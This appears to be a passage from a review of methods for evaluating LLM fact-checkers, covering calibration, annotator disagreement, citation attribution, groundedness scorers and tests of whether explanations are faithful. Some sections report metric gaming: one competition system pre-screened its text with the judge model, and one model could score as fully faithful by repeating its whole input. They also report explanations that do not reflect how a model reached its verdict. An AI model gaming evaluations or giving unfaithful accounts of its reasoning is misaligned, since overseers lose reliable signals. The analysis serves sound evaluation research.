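The constant score has a lower calibration error and Brier score than the original, although it carries no information about individual claims. Only AUROC reflects this loss of information. Correcting the overconfidence leaves AUROC unchanged because the claims stay in the same order.

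Abbasli and colleagues' results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, are an example of this. A basic score from GPT-4o's token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.090, a Brier score of 0.163 and an AUROC of 0.765. Their claim-by-claim method cut the calibration error to 0.006 but worsened the Brier score to 0.208 and the AUROC to 0.623. The basic score would have been better for choosing which answers to check, even though it was less well calibrated.

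The same method had a calibration error of 0.412 with GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, whose questions are built around common misconceptions. The model generated false claims with high confidence, and the method's scores reflected that confidence. This is worrying for fact-checking, much of which deals with misconceptions.

### Calibration results on fact-checking claims

Measuring calibration on fact-checks, unlike on trivia, requires deciding how to score a verdict of "uncertain". *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 95 claims, each with a gold label of true or false. One version could search the web and had to answer true or false. Another was an agent with several tools and could also answer "uncertain", which it did on six claims.

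| Version | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, answered claims | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Web search | 97.9% | 97.9% | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| Agent that can abstain | 91.6% | 97.8% | 0.051 | 0.039 |

The agent's worse scores result partly from the scoring rules. For the calibration error, Yang counted each "uncertain" as wrong but kept the confidence attached to it. An agent that was 90% sure the evidence was inadequate would therefore be scored as 90% confident and wrong. For the Brier score, Yang treated "uncertain" as a 50% chance that the claim was true, which carries a fixed penalty of 0.25. Six such verdicts add 0.016 to the average, nearly the whole difference between the agent and the search version.

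Abstaining doesn't seem to have helped much either. The percentages imply that both versions gave two wrong verdicts, so the agent abstained six times without making fewer mistakes. But with so few errors, the test is a weak measure of calibration. A model that is right 98% of the time will have a low calibration error if it states 98% confidence on everything.

In *R2VC*, Dixit and Pandey (2026) trained a separate calibrator, a small statistical model that predicts whether a verdict is correct. The calibrator used signals such as token probabilities, agreement among up to 12 sampled answers and the score of an inference model. On FEVER, their full system raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 74.5% to 84.7%. The calibration error fell only slightly, from 0.0143 to 0.0125, and the Brier score improved from 0.095 to 0.083.

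Those figures need caution because the results for a second dataset, VitaminC, are inconsistent with each other. Dixit and Pandey report an accuracy of 99.78%, a calibration error of 0.0077 and a Brier score of 0.073. The first two imply an average confidence of at least 99%, and a model with that accuracy and confidence can't have a Brier score above about 0.012. The three numbers may describe different sets of predictions, or one of them may be wrong.

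*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compared how likely a model found the same claim under a factual and a non-factual condition. Errors that affect both likelihoods tend to cancel out. The resulting confidence was much better calibrated, but no method they tried separated true from false statements well in languages with little training data, which they note makes good calibration less useful.

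### Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a score for claims that a model judges from memory, without evidence. The score has two parts, and both allow only the verdicts true and false.

The first part, certainty, uses the probabilities of the next word. Let p_T be the total probability of all tokens that mean "true", such as different spellings of the word, and p_F the total for "false". Then

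certainty = 1, if the two most probable tokens favour the same verdict
certainty = |p_T − p_F|, otherwise

The second part, consistency, tests whether the model's account of the facts survives a change of assumption. The model writes K explanations on the assumption that the claim is true and K on the assumption that it is false. An inference model then estimates the probability of a contradiction for each pair, in both directions, and the researchers average the results:

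consistency = 1 − average probability of contradiction

Given the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the answer should name Canberra whether it has to assume the claim is true or false, while a model that invents support for either assumption will give contradictory explanations. The final score combines certainty and consistency harmonically, so a low value on either lowers it sharply.

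Wang and colleagues compared the combined score with stated confidence and with each of its parts alone, using five models and three datasets. On 187 SciFact claims, the combined score reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error from 0.235 to 0.129.

| Model | Stated confidence | Certainty | Consistency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.371 | 0.368 | 0.300 | 0.335 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.363 | 0.323 | 0.235 | 0.210 |
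| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.235 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.129 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.331 | 0.194 | 0.293 | 0.199 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.266 | 0.281 | 0.124 | 0.135 |

The combined score beat stated confidence in all 15 comparisons across the three datasets. Wang and colleagues' own figures show that it had the lowest error of the four scores in only 5 of the 15, although they write that it did in nearly all settings. Consistency alone beat it in 9, and certainty did worse than stated confidence in 7. Most of the improvement seems to come from consistency.

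The definition of certainty can give a score of 1 to a model that is almost evenly split between verdicts. Suppose two spellings of "true" have probabilities of 0.26 and 0.25, while three spellings of "false" have 0.20, 0.16 and 0.13. The totals are 0.51 and 0.49, so the second line of the formula would give 0.02. But the two most probable tokens both mean "true", so the first line applies and certainty is 1. Such cases are probably rare in models that put nearly all their probability on one token, but they would be most likely in the models whose uncertainty is worth measuring.

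The gap between two probabilities also differs from the probability of being right. If a model gives its verdict 80% and is right 80% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its certainty is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Treating 0.6 as its confidence would produce a calibration error of 0.2. For an overconfident model, using the gap could make the error look smaller. The paper's appendix describes a different calculation for the calibration test that converts a difference in log-probabilities into a probability, so the reported errors may not come from the formula above.

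Consistency has a more serious problem, because it treats neutral pairs of explanations as favourably as entailing ones. Suppose the inference model assigns one pair 90% entailment, 5% neutral and 5% contradiction, and another pair 5% entailment, 90% neutral and 5% contradiction. Both score 0.95. For the bridge claim, "New bridges often shorten journeys" and "Commuting times depend on many factors" would probably score very highly, though neither contains any information about the Alder bridge.

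The paper's example of weak consistency has this flaw. One explanation is "Sydney is often mistaken for the capital due to its prominence", and the other is that Canberra is the capital, though Sydney is culturally significant. The two agree, so the formula should give them a high score. Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge this by describing explanations with high consistency and low certainty as leaning towards neutral. Replacing the score with the probability of entailment would distinguish agreement from vagueness, but explanations that state the same facts in different words might then score too low.

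Despite these flaws, the score seems good enough for deciding when a model should search for evidence, though its value shouldn't be read as the chance that a verdict is correct. Wang and colleagues used it this way and compared it with FIRE, an existing system that makes the same decision from stated confidence. When both used the same search module, their score led to a higher macro F1 with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

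### When annotators disagree

All of these tests assume that each claim has one correct verdict. Suppose ten people read the evidence about the bridge, and six choose "refuted", three "not enough information" and one "supported". A model that gives those verdicts probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 matches the division of opinion exactly. But if every claim divided people this way, the model's top verdict would match the majority 100% of the time while its confidence was only 60%, so its calibration error would be 0.40.

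In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem on ChaosNLI, a set of natural language inference examples with 100 human labels each. They scored a hypothetical perfect model, which gave each label a probability equal to the share of people who chose it. Its calibration error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an actual model.

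They proposed comparing the model's probabilities directly with the human shares. One measure subtracts the entropy of the human labels from the model's entropy. A stricter one is the total variation distance:

distance = ½ Σ |p_i − h_i|

Here h_i is the share of people who chose verdict i. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two distributions have no verdict in common. The labels from the ten people above have an entropy of 0.90. Compared with those labels, three models would score as follows.

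| Refuted / not enough information / supported | Difference in entropy | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 | −0.79 | 0.38 |
| 0.10 / 0.20 / 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.60 |

The third model is as uncertain as the first but favours the opposite verdict, and only the distance shows this. The second model is far too confident, yet it would rank first on a Brier score based on the majority label.

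Adjusting a model to fit majority labels can therefore make it worse. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, simulated data in which one group of items had labels split 70% to 30%. They adjusted a model's temperature to fit the majority labels, a standard correction. The calibration error against those labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the error against labels drawn from the true split rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. On real data, fitting the correction to one randomly chosen annotation per item worked about as well as fitting it to the full set of labels. Neither option is possible when a dataset stores only the majority verdict.

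The number of annotators limits what these comparisons can show. If 60% of all possible annotators would choose "refuted", the share in a sample of 100 will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and the share in a sample of five by about 22. AmbiFC has up to five labels per section, so it is closer to the sample of five.

With a single label per claim, the distance even rewards overconfidence. Suppose opinion splits 70% to 30% and one randomly chosen person supplies the label. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average distance of 0.42, while one that assigns all its probability to the majority verdict has a lower, and so better, average of 0.30. The Brier score is the better choice when labels are scarce because it favors the model that matches the split in opinion, with 0.21 against 0.30.

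Matching the split among human annotators makes sense only when the split reflects real ambiguity, as with a claim about the legal drinking age that names no country. If three of ten annotators overlooked a sentence in the evidence, a model shouldn't reproduce their mistake.

When a model's probabilities aren't available, a tester can ask it to estimate what share of annotators would choose each label, which is different from asking how confident it is in its own verdict. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared these estimates with the label frequencies in ten sampled answers. On the items that divided people most, the estimates were closer to the human split in 98% of comparisons, but sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label. The tasks covered hate speech, emotions and preferences between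 chatbot replies, so the results may not carry over to fact-checking.

On those divided items, models trained to reason on problems with a single checkable answer came closer to the human split than comparable conventional models in only 18% of comparisons. In the experiments in *Bridging the Gap* (2025), models that had to give probabilities for two labels tended to repeat a few pairs, such as 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.8 and 0.2, largely regardless of how much people disagreed.

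## Comparing explanations with the evidence and with human reasoning

A model can give the right verdict with well-calibrated confidence and still justify it by citing a survey that never took place. To catch this, a tester has to compare the explanation with something else, usually the evidence or an explanation written by a person.

### Citation masking and recovery

Many systems have the model cite its evidence by passage number. The usual automatic check gives an inference model the cited passage as the premise and the sentence that cites it as the hypothesis. However, this check leaves out the surrounding sentences, and a sentence such as "That figure is now out of date" means little without them.

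Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, designed a test that keeps the whole explanation in view:

1. A model receives a claim, its verdict and some numbered passages, and writes an explanation that cites the passages.
2. The researchers choose one passage and delete its number wherever the explanation cites it.
3. An annotator reads the altered explanation and the evidence, and marks every sentence that should cite the chosen passage.
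4. The researchers compare the marked sentences with the ones that originally cited it.

Precision is the share of marked sentences that originally cited the passage, and recall is the share of the original citing sentences that the annotator marked. Suppose an explanation about the Alder bridge cites the university survey in its second and fourth sentences, and the annotator marks the second and third. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.5.

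The researchers sampled 100 claims from PolitiHop, a dataset of political claims. One was that Facebook would donate a dollar each time somebody shared a photograph of a sick boy. Three models each wrote explanations, once from passages people had selected and once from passages the model had selected itself. Five crowd workers annotated each claim. The average F1 scores are given below.

| Model | Passages selected by people | Passages selected by the model |
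|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

A sentence can score low even when the evidence supports it. If two passages report the same figure, an annotator may reasonably attach the sentence to either. A sentence that misreports the evidence can also score well. "A survey a year later found an average of 24 minutes" obviously refers to the university survey, so an annotator might restore the citation without noticing that the true figure is 34. The test is therefore better at finding misplaced citations than misreported facts.

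Xing and colleagues then automated the annotators' task. Language models agreed with people much more closely than inference models did, probably because they could read the whole explanation. Automation let the researchers mask every passage in turn. With GPT-4 as the annotator and an F1 threshold of 0.6, 31% of GPT-4's own explanations counted as fully attributed when people had selected the evidence, compared with 9% when GPT-4 had selected it. The researchers conclude that having people select the evidence leads to better explanations.

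The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The 31% rises to 66% when GPT-3.5 is the annotator and falls to 19% with Mistral, a smaller model. The people in the study also scored GPT-4's explanations higher when it had selected its own evidence, while all six language models that annotated the same sample scored them lower in that condition. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, so these rates don't describe current models.

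### Automatic groundedness scorers

Other automatic scorers ignore citations and compare the whole explanation with the evidence. Four of them work as follows:

- FactCC is a classifier whose developers trained it on altered sentences, for example with a negation added or a pronoun swapped.
- QAGS turns the explanation's statements into questions and checks whether the evidence gives matching answers.
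- UniEval is a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about the quality of a text.
- G-Eval gives a general language model a list of criteria and steps and asks it for a rating from 1 to 5.

*Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims* (Marinov, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested all four on explanations that Llama 3.1 8B had written for 350 PolitiFact claims. Marinov added up to three sentences to the end of each explanation. Some were true but irrelevant to the claim, and others were on topic but unsupported by the evidence. A good scorer should give lower scores in both cases. The table shows average scores, with G-Eval's ratings converted to the same scale as the others.

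| Scorer | Original explanation | Three unrelated sentences added | Three unsupported sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| UniEval | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| QAGS | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| G-Eval | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

FactCC and UniEval scores fell for off-topic sentences but rose slightly for unsupported sentences that stayed on topic. This is a serious weakness, because a reader is much more likely to believe an invented survey of 5,000 drivers than a stray remark about another subject. Only G-Eval's average score fell in both cases, and the drop was small.

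This thesis is one student's project and used adapted versions of the scorers. The QAGS version compared each full sentence with a short answer taken from the evidence, which may explain why its scores were always low. Nobody labelled the original explanations for groundedness, so the thesis can't show how accurate any scorer is. The four scorers' results barely correlated with each other (between −0.12 and 0.09), which is a bad sign because they should measure the same property.

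The G-Eval result probably reflects the model that Marinov ran it on. The original method uses GPT-4, but Marinov used Llama 3.1 8B, the same small model that had written the explanations. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well many models judge whether a document supports a statement, using 12 datasets. Llama 3.1 8B had an average macro F1 of 56.3 out of 100, not far above guessing. GPT-4o scored 76.1, o3 82.1 and GPT-5.2 86.1.

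They trained their own detector, FaithLens, from that same Llama model, and it scored 86.4. GPT-5.2 did better on seven of the 12 sets and FaithLens on four, so the two performed about equally well. Running FaithLens on 1,200 examples cost about 10 cents, compared with about $15 for GPT-5.2. Using a capable language model as the judge also fits earlier findings. In *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) found that such judges were commonly the closest to human judgement in summarisation, question answering and translation.

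In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) built 3,396 legal claims from decisions of New York's highest court and had models label each as supported, refuted or not found in the decision. The best models reached an accuracy of 0.97, but across models, unsupported claims were harder to detect than claims that the decision contradicted. Models accepted some unsupported claims even when given the full text. Fabricated but plausible citations caused the largest drop in performance.

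### Good scores from copied sentences

Even a perfect groundedness scorer would give full marks to an explanation that copied sentences from the evidence without connecting them to the verdict. A recent competition nearly demonstrated this. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) set a task in which teams generate a full fact-checking article from a claim, its verdict and a set of sources. The final score averaged four measures: citation precision, citation recall, the share of sources cited, and entailment between the generated article and one written by a professional.

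*UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes the system that came second of 11, which builds articles from source sentences instead of having a language model write them. It takes an early sentence from each source, puts "According to" and the website's name in front of it, and adds a fixed opening and conclusion. The competition used a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to judge whether sources supported the sentences citing them. Galat and Rizoiu ran the same judge with the same prompt on their candidate sentences, and if it rejected one, they tried the next. Their system scored 0.484, 0.062 behind the winner. When a 30-billion-parameter model wrote the articles instead, the score fell by 0.070 in a test on 50 claims.

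The comparison with professional articles didn't prevent this. Galat and Rizoiu found that text scored higher on entailment if it imitated the style of the human articles, whether or not the facts matched. Length also affects the score, because half of the entailment measure depends on how much of the human article the generated one entails. The human articles averaged 2,105 words, while the system in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026) wrote 250 to 450. An article that short can be accurate and tell readers enough but still leave out most of what the professional wrote.

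### Leading a second model to the right label

A more direct test of whether an explanation justifies its conclusion is to see what another reader concludes from it. Si and colleagues built such a test into FaithLens's training. FaithLens reads a document and a statement, writes an explanation, and labels the statement as supported or unsupported. A weaker model, an untrained copy of Llama 3.1 8B, then reads the document, statement and explanation and chooses its own label. FaithLens earns one point if its own label is correct, another if the weaker model's label is correct, and a third for using the right format.

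Awarding a point for the weaker model's label seems to improve explanations. Without it, the average rating GPT-4.1 gave them fell from 90.4 to 84.7, while accuracy at detecting unsupported statements hardly changed. On 120 examples, people found FaithLens's explanation more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%, but they slightly preferred GPT-4o's for readability.

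An explanation can receive this point without explaining anything. It could just state the answer, or the weaker model might have chosen the right label anyway. Si and colleagues address the second problem when they select the first training examples. They keep an explanation only if adding it makes the correct label more probable, but the later reward doesn't include this comparison.

The reward also depends on the gold label, not on FaithLens's own label. If FaithLens wrongly decides that a statement is supported, an explanation that accurately describes its mistaken reasoning would probably mislead the weaker model and go unrewarded, while one that contradicted FaithLens's label could be rewarded. This training favours explanations that teach the right answer, which are useful to readers but may not describe how the model decided. FaithLens also writes a chain of thought before each explanation,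 and GPT-4.1 rated these chains of thought only 75.5 on average. If the chain of thought influenced the label more than the explanation did, GPT-4.1 gave the less faithful text higher ratings.

### Word overlap with journalists' explanations

Researchers who have human explanations often start by counting the words they share with the model's explanations. In ROUGE, a set of scores from summarisation research, ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Each combines precision (the share of the model's words that match) and recall (the share of the human's words that match) into an F1 score.

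Suppose a journalist wrote "The bridge has not halved the commute." Two possible explanations from a model would score as follows.

| Model's explanation | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge has halved the commute. | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Journeys take 34 minutes, down from 40. | 0 | 0 |

The sentence with the opposite meaning scores very high, and the one that gives the actual reason scores zero. Metrics that compare meaning instead of exact words, such as BERTScore, would recognise more paraphrases. But a text can closely match the reference on any of these metrics and still contain false statements, as *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

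In *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, Kotonya and Toni used ROUGE to evaluate a system that summarises fact-checking and news articles into explanations. The system's ROUGE-1 score was 32.3 out of 100. Copying the first three sentences of each article scored 29.0, and the upper bound for selecting whole sentences was 39.2. This range is so narrow that it is hard to tell good explanations from bad ones by their scores.

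One of their examples concerns a claim that Medicare covers hospital patients aged 76 and over only if their primary care physician admits them. The system's explanation included the sentence "It's not the same age limit on medicare coverage." A second version, trained on claims outside public health, explained clearly that the law contains no such requirement, but its average ROUGE-1 score was lower, at 31.4.

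Both versions worked from articles that often already contained the answer. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) criticises an earlier summarising system for relying on such articles, which fact-checkers write only after verifying the claim.

### Coherence

Kotonya and Toni recognised that ROUGE gave an incomplete picture and proposed three properties that a person or an inference model can check:

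- Strong global coherence: every sentence in the explanation entails the claim.
- Weak global coherence: no sentence in the explanation contradicts the claim.
- Local coherence: no two sentences in the explanation contradict each other.

A good explanation of a false claim will contradict it, so Kotonya and Toni count contradictions of false claims as neutral. This lets a good explanation pass the weak test. It still can't pass the strong test, which requires every sentence to entail the claim, because any sentence that entails a false claim must itself be false. This problem affects a good part of their dataset. Their table lists 3,570 false claims and 6,176 true ones, although they describe most of the claims as false.

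Five people checked explanations for 25 claims, and three inference models checked the whole test set. The table shows how many explanations had each property, with the range across the three inference models.

| Property | Journalists' text, people | Journalists' text, inference models | System's text, people | System's text, inference models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong global | 76.8% | 1.3–8.7% | 60.4% | 0.6–7.6% |
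| Weak global | 98.4% | 75.9–87.6% | 76.8% | 76.2–89.7% |
| Local | 65.6% | 52.1–55.2% | 59.3% | 60.1–64.6% |

The large gap on strong coherence may come from the questionnaire, which asked people whether the explanation was relevant to the claim. An explanation can easily be relevant without entailing the claim.

Kotonya and Toni conclude that inference models are a reliable substitute for people on the other two properties. The models' percentages are fairly close to the human ones, but the models don't reproduce people's comparisons of the journalists' text with the system's. On weak coherence, people rated the journalists' text much higher than the system's, while the inference models scored the two almost equally. On local coherence, people rated the journalists' text higher, but all three inference models scored the system's higher. The human results are uncertain too. Chance-corrected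 agreement among the five people ranged from 0.06 to 0.48, depending on the question and on who wrote the explanation, and Kotonya and Toni call for a larger study.

### Reasoning graphs for 84 false claims

Two explanations can share few words and still make the same argument, so Ghafoor and colleagues tried to compare the arguments themselves on their 84 false health claims. For each claim, they compared the relevant part of the expert's published review with one explanation from a run in which the model had read the full study, followed detailed instructions and answered "incorrect".

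GPT-5 converted every explanation, human or machine, into a reasoning graph. Each graph links the claim to the study's context (such as its design and population), then to its findings, then to a premise that explains why the claim doesn't follow, and finally to one of nine types of fallacy. GPT-5 had to copy the text for each part verbatim from the explanation. The researchers then divided each graph into separate lines of argument, one for each type of fallacy.

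For the Alder bridge, one line of reasoning might start with the council's figures for the first month, which show a fall from 40 minutes to 20, and end with the premise that one month is too short to establish a lasting change. Its label would be hasty generalisation. Another might start with the same figures but end with the objection that the claim leaves out the later survey, which would be a fallacy of exclusion.

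A model's line of argument counted as matching an expert's if both had the same fallacy label and their corresponding parts had a similarity rating of at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-5, Qwen3-32B and Claude Opus 4.7 each rated the similarity, and the researchers used the majority rating, or the median if all three differed.

Lines that didn't match went through further checks. GPT-5 wrote five questions about each part and answered them twice, once from the part and once from the full study. One researcher compared the answers, marked the part as ungrounded if any pair differed, and then looked again at the parts that failed. The same three models rated the grounded lines from 0 to 2 on how relevant they were to the claim and on how sufficient they were to justify the verdict. The researchers accepted only lines that scored 2 on both.

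| Result | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with reasoning that matched an expert's | 32.1% | 15.5% | 8.3% |
| Total lines of argument | 158 | 127 | 84 |
| Lines that matched an expert's | 19.0% | 10.2% | 11.9% |
| Lines that differed but passed the checks | 62.7% | 70.1% | 75.0% |
| Lines not grounded in the study | 6.3% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| Lines grounded but not relevant or sufficient enough | 12.0% | 11.0% | 7.1% |

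For all three models, more than 80% of the lines either matched an expert's or were acceptable alternatives. In a case about hydroxychloroquine, the expert objected only that the claim was a hasty generalisation. The model made the same objection and added that the claim left out relevant evidence, which passed the checks as a valid second argument. Most of the rejected lines were grounded in the study but inadequate as arguments, so a groundedness scorer alone would have missed them.

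The percentages in the first row cover all 84 claims, including those on which the model gave the wrong verdict. This lowers Claude's figure in particular. Among only the claims on which each model gave the expected verdict, Claude and Qwen each matched an expert on about a fifth, and GPT-5 on about two fifths. GPT-5's lead is fairly clear, but Qwen matched an expert on 13 claims and Claude on seven, a difference that could be due to chance.

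### How far the graph results can be trusted

The matching rule is too strict in one respect and too loose in another. An objection that the bridge claim relies on one good month could reasonably count as either a hasty generalisation or a fallacy of exclusion. If GPT-5 gave the expert's version one label and the model's version the other, identical reasoning would fail to match. However, the scoring instructions give a 3 to texts that discuss the same aspect of a question but take different positions on it, so two parts of an argument could count as similar even though they disagree.

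The acceptance rates depend heavily on a second look by one researcher, who knew which model had written each explanation. The researcher rechecked only failures, so the second look could only raise the rates. It raised the share of Qwen's lines that were grounded but unmatched from 49.6% to 81.1%. The same share rose by 12 points for GPT-5 and 13 for Claude. Without the second look, at most 60% of all Qwen's lines could have been accepted, instead of 80%. Ghafoor and colleagues acknowledge that they need several annotators who don't know which model they are judging.

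The three models under test were also the judges, and GPT-5 also built the graphs. Taking the majority rating limits the effect of one model favouring its own text, but it doesn't help if all three prefer the way language models argue. A human annotator checked GPT-5's graphs and the researchers report strong agreement, but the check covered only graphs of GPT-5's own explanations.

A more basic problem with the verdict results is that a program that always answered "incorrect" would score 100% on these claims, so the models' higher scores without the study are hard to interpret. Even with the detailed instructions, reading the full study raised the rate at which the models called false claims correct, from 4.8% to 23.8% for Qwen, from 7.5% to 15.9% for GPT-5 and from 12.7% to 38.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

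One possible reason is that providing the study changes the model's task. The model then has to decide whether the claim represents the study fairly, and a claim that distorts a real finding will often resemble that finding. A model that sees only the claim may reach the expected verdict through general scepticism or a remembered fact-check. Adding true claims to the test would help to separate these explanations. Claude Opus's poor result may also be specific to that model, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the expected verdict on 76.2% of claims in a single run with the full study.

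The expert reviews are public, so the models could have memorised them, which would also make their reasoning look more like the experts'. On ten newer claims, however, 64.7% of GPT-5's reasoning matched the experts', a higher rate than on the main set. That percentage is consistent with 11 of 17 lines of argument, which is too few to show whether memorisation affected the result.

A stricter matching rule and independent judges still wouldn't show how the model reached its verdict. GPT-5 rejected 85% of the claims without seeing the study, so it might have given many of the same verdicts whatever the study contained. Its explanations could still quote the study accurately, match the expert's argument and pass every check. In the citation-masking experiment and the article-writing competition, the researchers supplied the verdict, so the explanation couldn't describe how the model had reached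 it. Hasan and colleagues told their model to report any conflict between the evidence and the supplied verdict instead of rationalising the verdict. This would make the article more honest, but the verdict would still come from the researchers.

All of these methods compare one finished text with another, and none looks inside the model.

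## Perturbation experiments on faithfulness

Researchers also make small changes, called perturbations, to the input and run the model again, because comparing finished texts can't establish what led the model to its verdict.

### Inserting a word

Most of this research builds on a test by Atanasova and colleagues, the counterfactual test. For the Alder bridge claim, it would work as follows:

1. The model reads the claim and the passages, returns "refuted" and explains why.
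2. The tester inserts a word or a few neighbouring words, for example by changing "survey" to "preliminary survey".
3. The model reads the edited text afresh and gives a new verdict and a new explanation.
4. If the verdict is still "refuted", the tester tries another insertion. If it has changed, the tester looks for the inserted word in the new explanation. An explanation that doesn't mention it counts as unfaithful.

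Atanasova and colleagues trained a second model, the editor, to propose words that would push the first model towards a different answer. They tried four candidates from the editor at each of four random positions. For comparison, they made the same number of attempts with random adjectives and adverbs.

The experiments tested four set-ups of T5-base, a small language model, on three datasets. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In CoS-E, it answers multiple-choice common-sense questions, and in ComVE, it identifies which of two sentences violates common sense.

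The researchers reported two rates. The first is the share of changed predictions whose new explanation left out the inserted words. The second is the share of all test instances where they found such a failure. The table shows the set-up with the highest second rate on each dataset, using both the editor's words and the random ones.

| Dataset | Instances with a changed prediction | Inserted words missing, share of changed predictions | Inserted words missing, share of all instances |
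|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 67.3% | 55.0% | 37.0% |
| CoS-E | 67.5% | 87.5% | 59.0% |
| ComVE | 61.8% | 84.0% | 51.9% |

Atanasova and colleagues warn that these figures are not overall estimates of unfaithfulness. The test covers only explanations of predictions that an insertion has changed, and its results depend on how well the editor finds such insertions and on the number of attempts. In one e-SNLI set-up, the second rate was 23% with random words, 26% with the editor's words and 35% with both. A low rate could therefore mean that the explanations are faithful or that the tester didn't search hard enough.

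Their other test builds a new input from the explanation. In one example, a model answered "neutral" and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. When the researchers gave it "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis, it answered "entailment", so its stated reason was not enough to produce its original answer. With this test, the researchers found unfaithful explanations for 8% to 10% of e-SNLI instances and 23% to 40% of ComVE instances. The test relies on explanations that follow simple templates, and they couldn't adapt it to CoS-E.

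### Shifts that leave the verdict unchanged

The counterfactual test treats an insertion as important only if the top verdict changes. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out that a word that raises a verdict's probability from 49% to 51% would count, but one that raises it from 1% to 49% would not. They also found that a model can score 0% unfaithful by repeating its whole input as the explanation, since this always includes the inserted word but gives no information about the model's reasons.

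Their alternative, the Correlational Counterfactual Test, uses the total variation distance to measure how much the insertion shifts all of the model's probabilities. This is the same measure used earlier to compare a model's probabilities with the spread of human labels.

Suppose a model first assigns probabilities of 0.90 to "refuted", 0.06 to "not enough information" and 0.04 to "supported". After the tester changes "survey" to "online survey", the probabilities are 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08. They have changed by 0.40, 0.36 and 0.04, and the distance is half the sum of these changes, or 0.40. The verdict is still "refuted", so the original test would discard this result.

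The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 if it does, 0 if not). It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that mentions are unrelated to a word's effect. The invented example below compares three models that respond identically to four insertions but give different explanations.

| Inserted word | Distance | Verdict changes | Model A mentions it | Model B mentions it | Model C mentions it |
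|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| preliminary | 0.60 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| online | 0.40 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| new | 0.10 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| local | 0.10 | No | No | No | Yes |

All three pass the original test because they mention "preliminary". On the new test, A scores 0.94 and B scores 0.24. C mentions everything, so its mentions don't vary and the correlation is undefined.

Siegel and colleagues applied both tests to three Llama 2 models, using random adjectives and adverbs. These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, when it explained its answer after giving it. ECQA is a newer dataset of common-sense questions, with longer human explanations than CoS-E.

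| Dataset | Inserted word missing, share of changed predictions | Correlational score |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations look the most faithful on the first measure and the least faithful on the second. They repeated large parts of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words, whether or not those words had any effect. The model may have copied this pattern from the 20 examples with human explanations in its prompt.

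A version of the test for explanations of uncertainty replaces the distance with the change in predictive entropy.

### Model size and length

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 75 open models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. It used the same three datasets as the 2024 study, with 20,000 insertions in each. Within each family, larger models gave more faithful explanations, and every measure of faithfulness rose with accuracy on the task.

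The researchers also found that correlation favours short explanations. Random insertions seldom change a prediction. For Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE, only 1.4% did. When influential words are this rare, mentioning many harmless words costs more than missing a few influential ones. They showed this with a simpler score, the phi-CCT, which correlates two yes-or-no facts: whether the prediction changed and whether the explanation mentions the word. Applying their formula to two invented styles of explanation gives these scores:

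| Style | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Score if 1% of insertions change the verdict | Score if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 2% | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Long | 90% | 30% | 0.13 | 0.61 |

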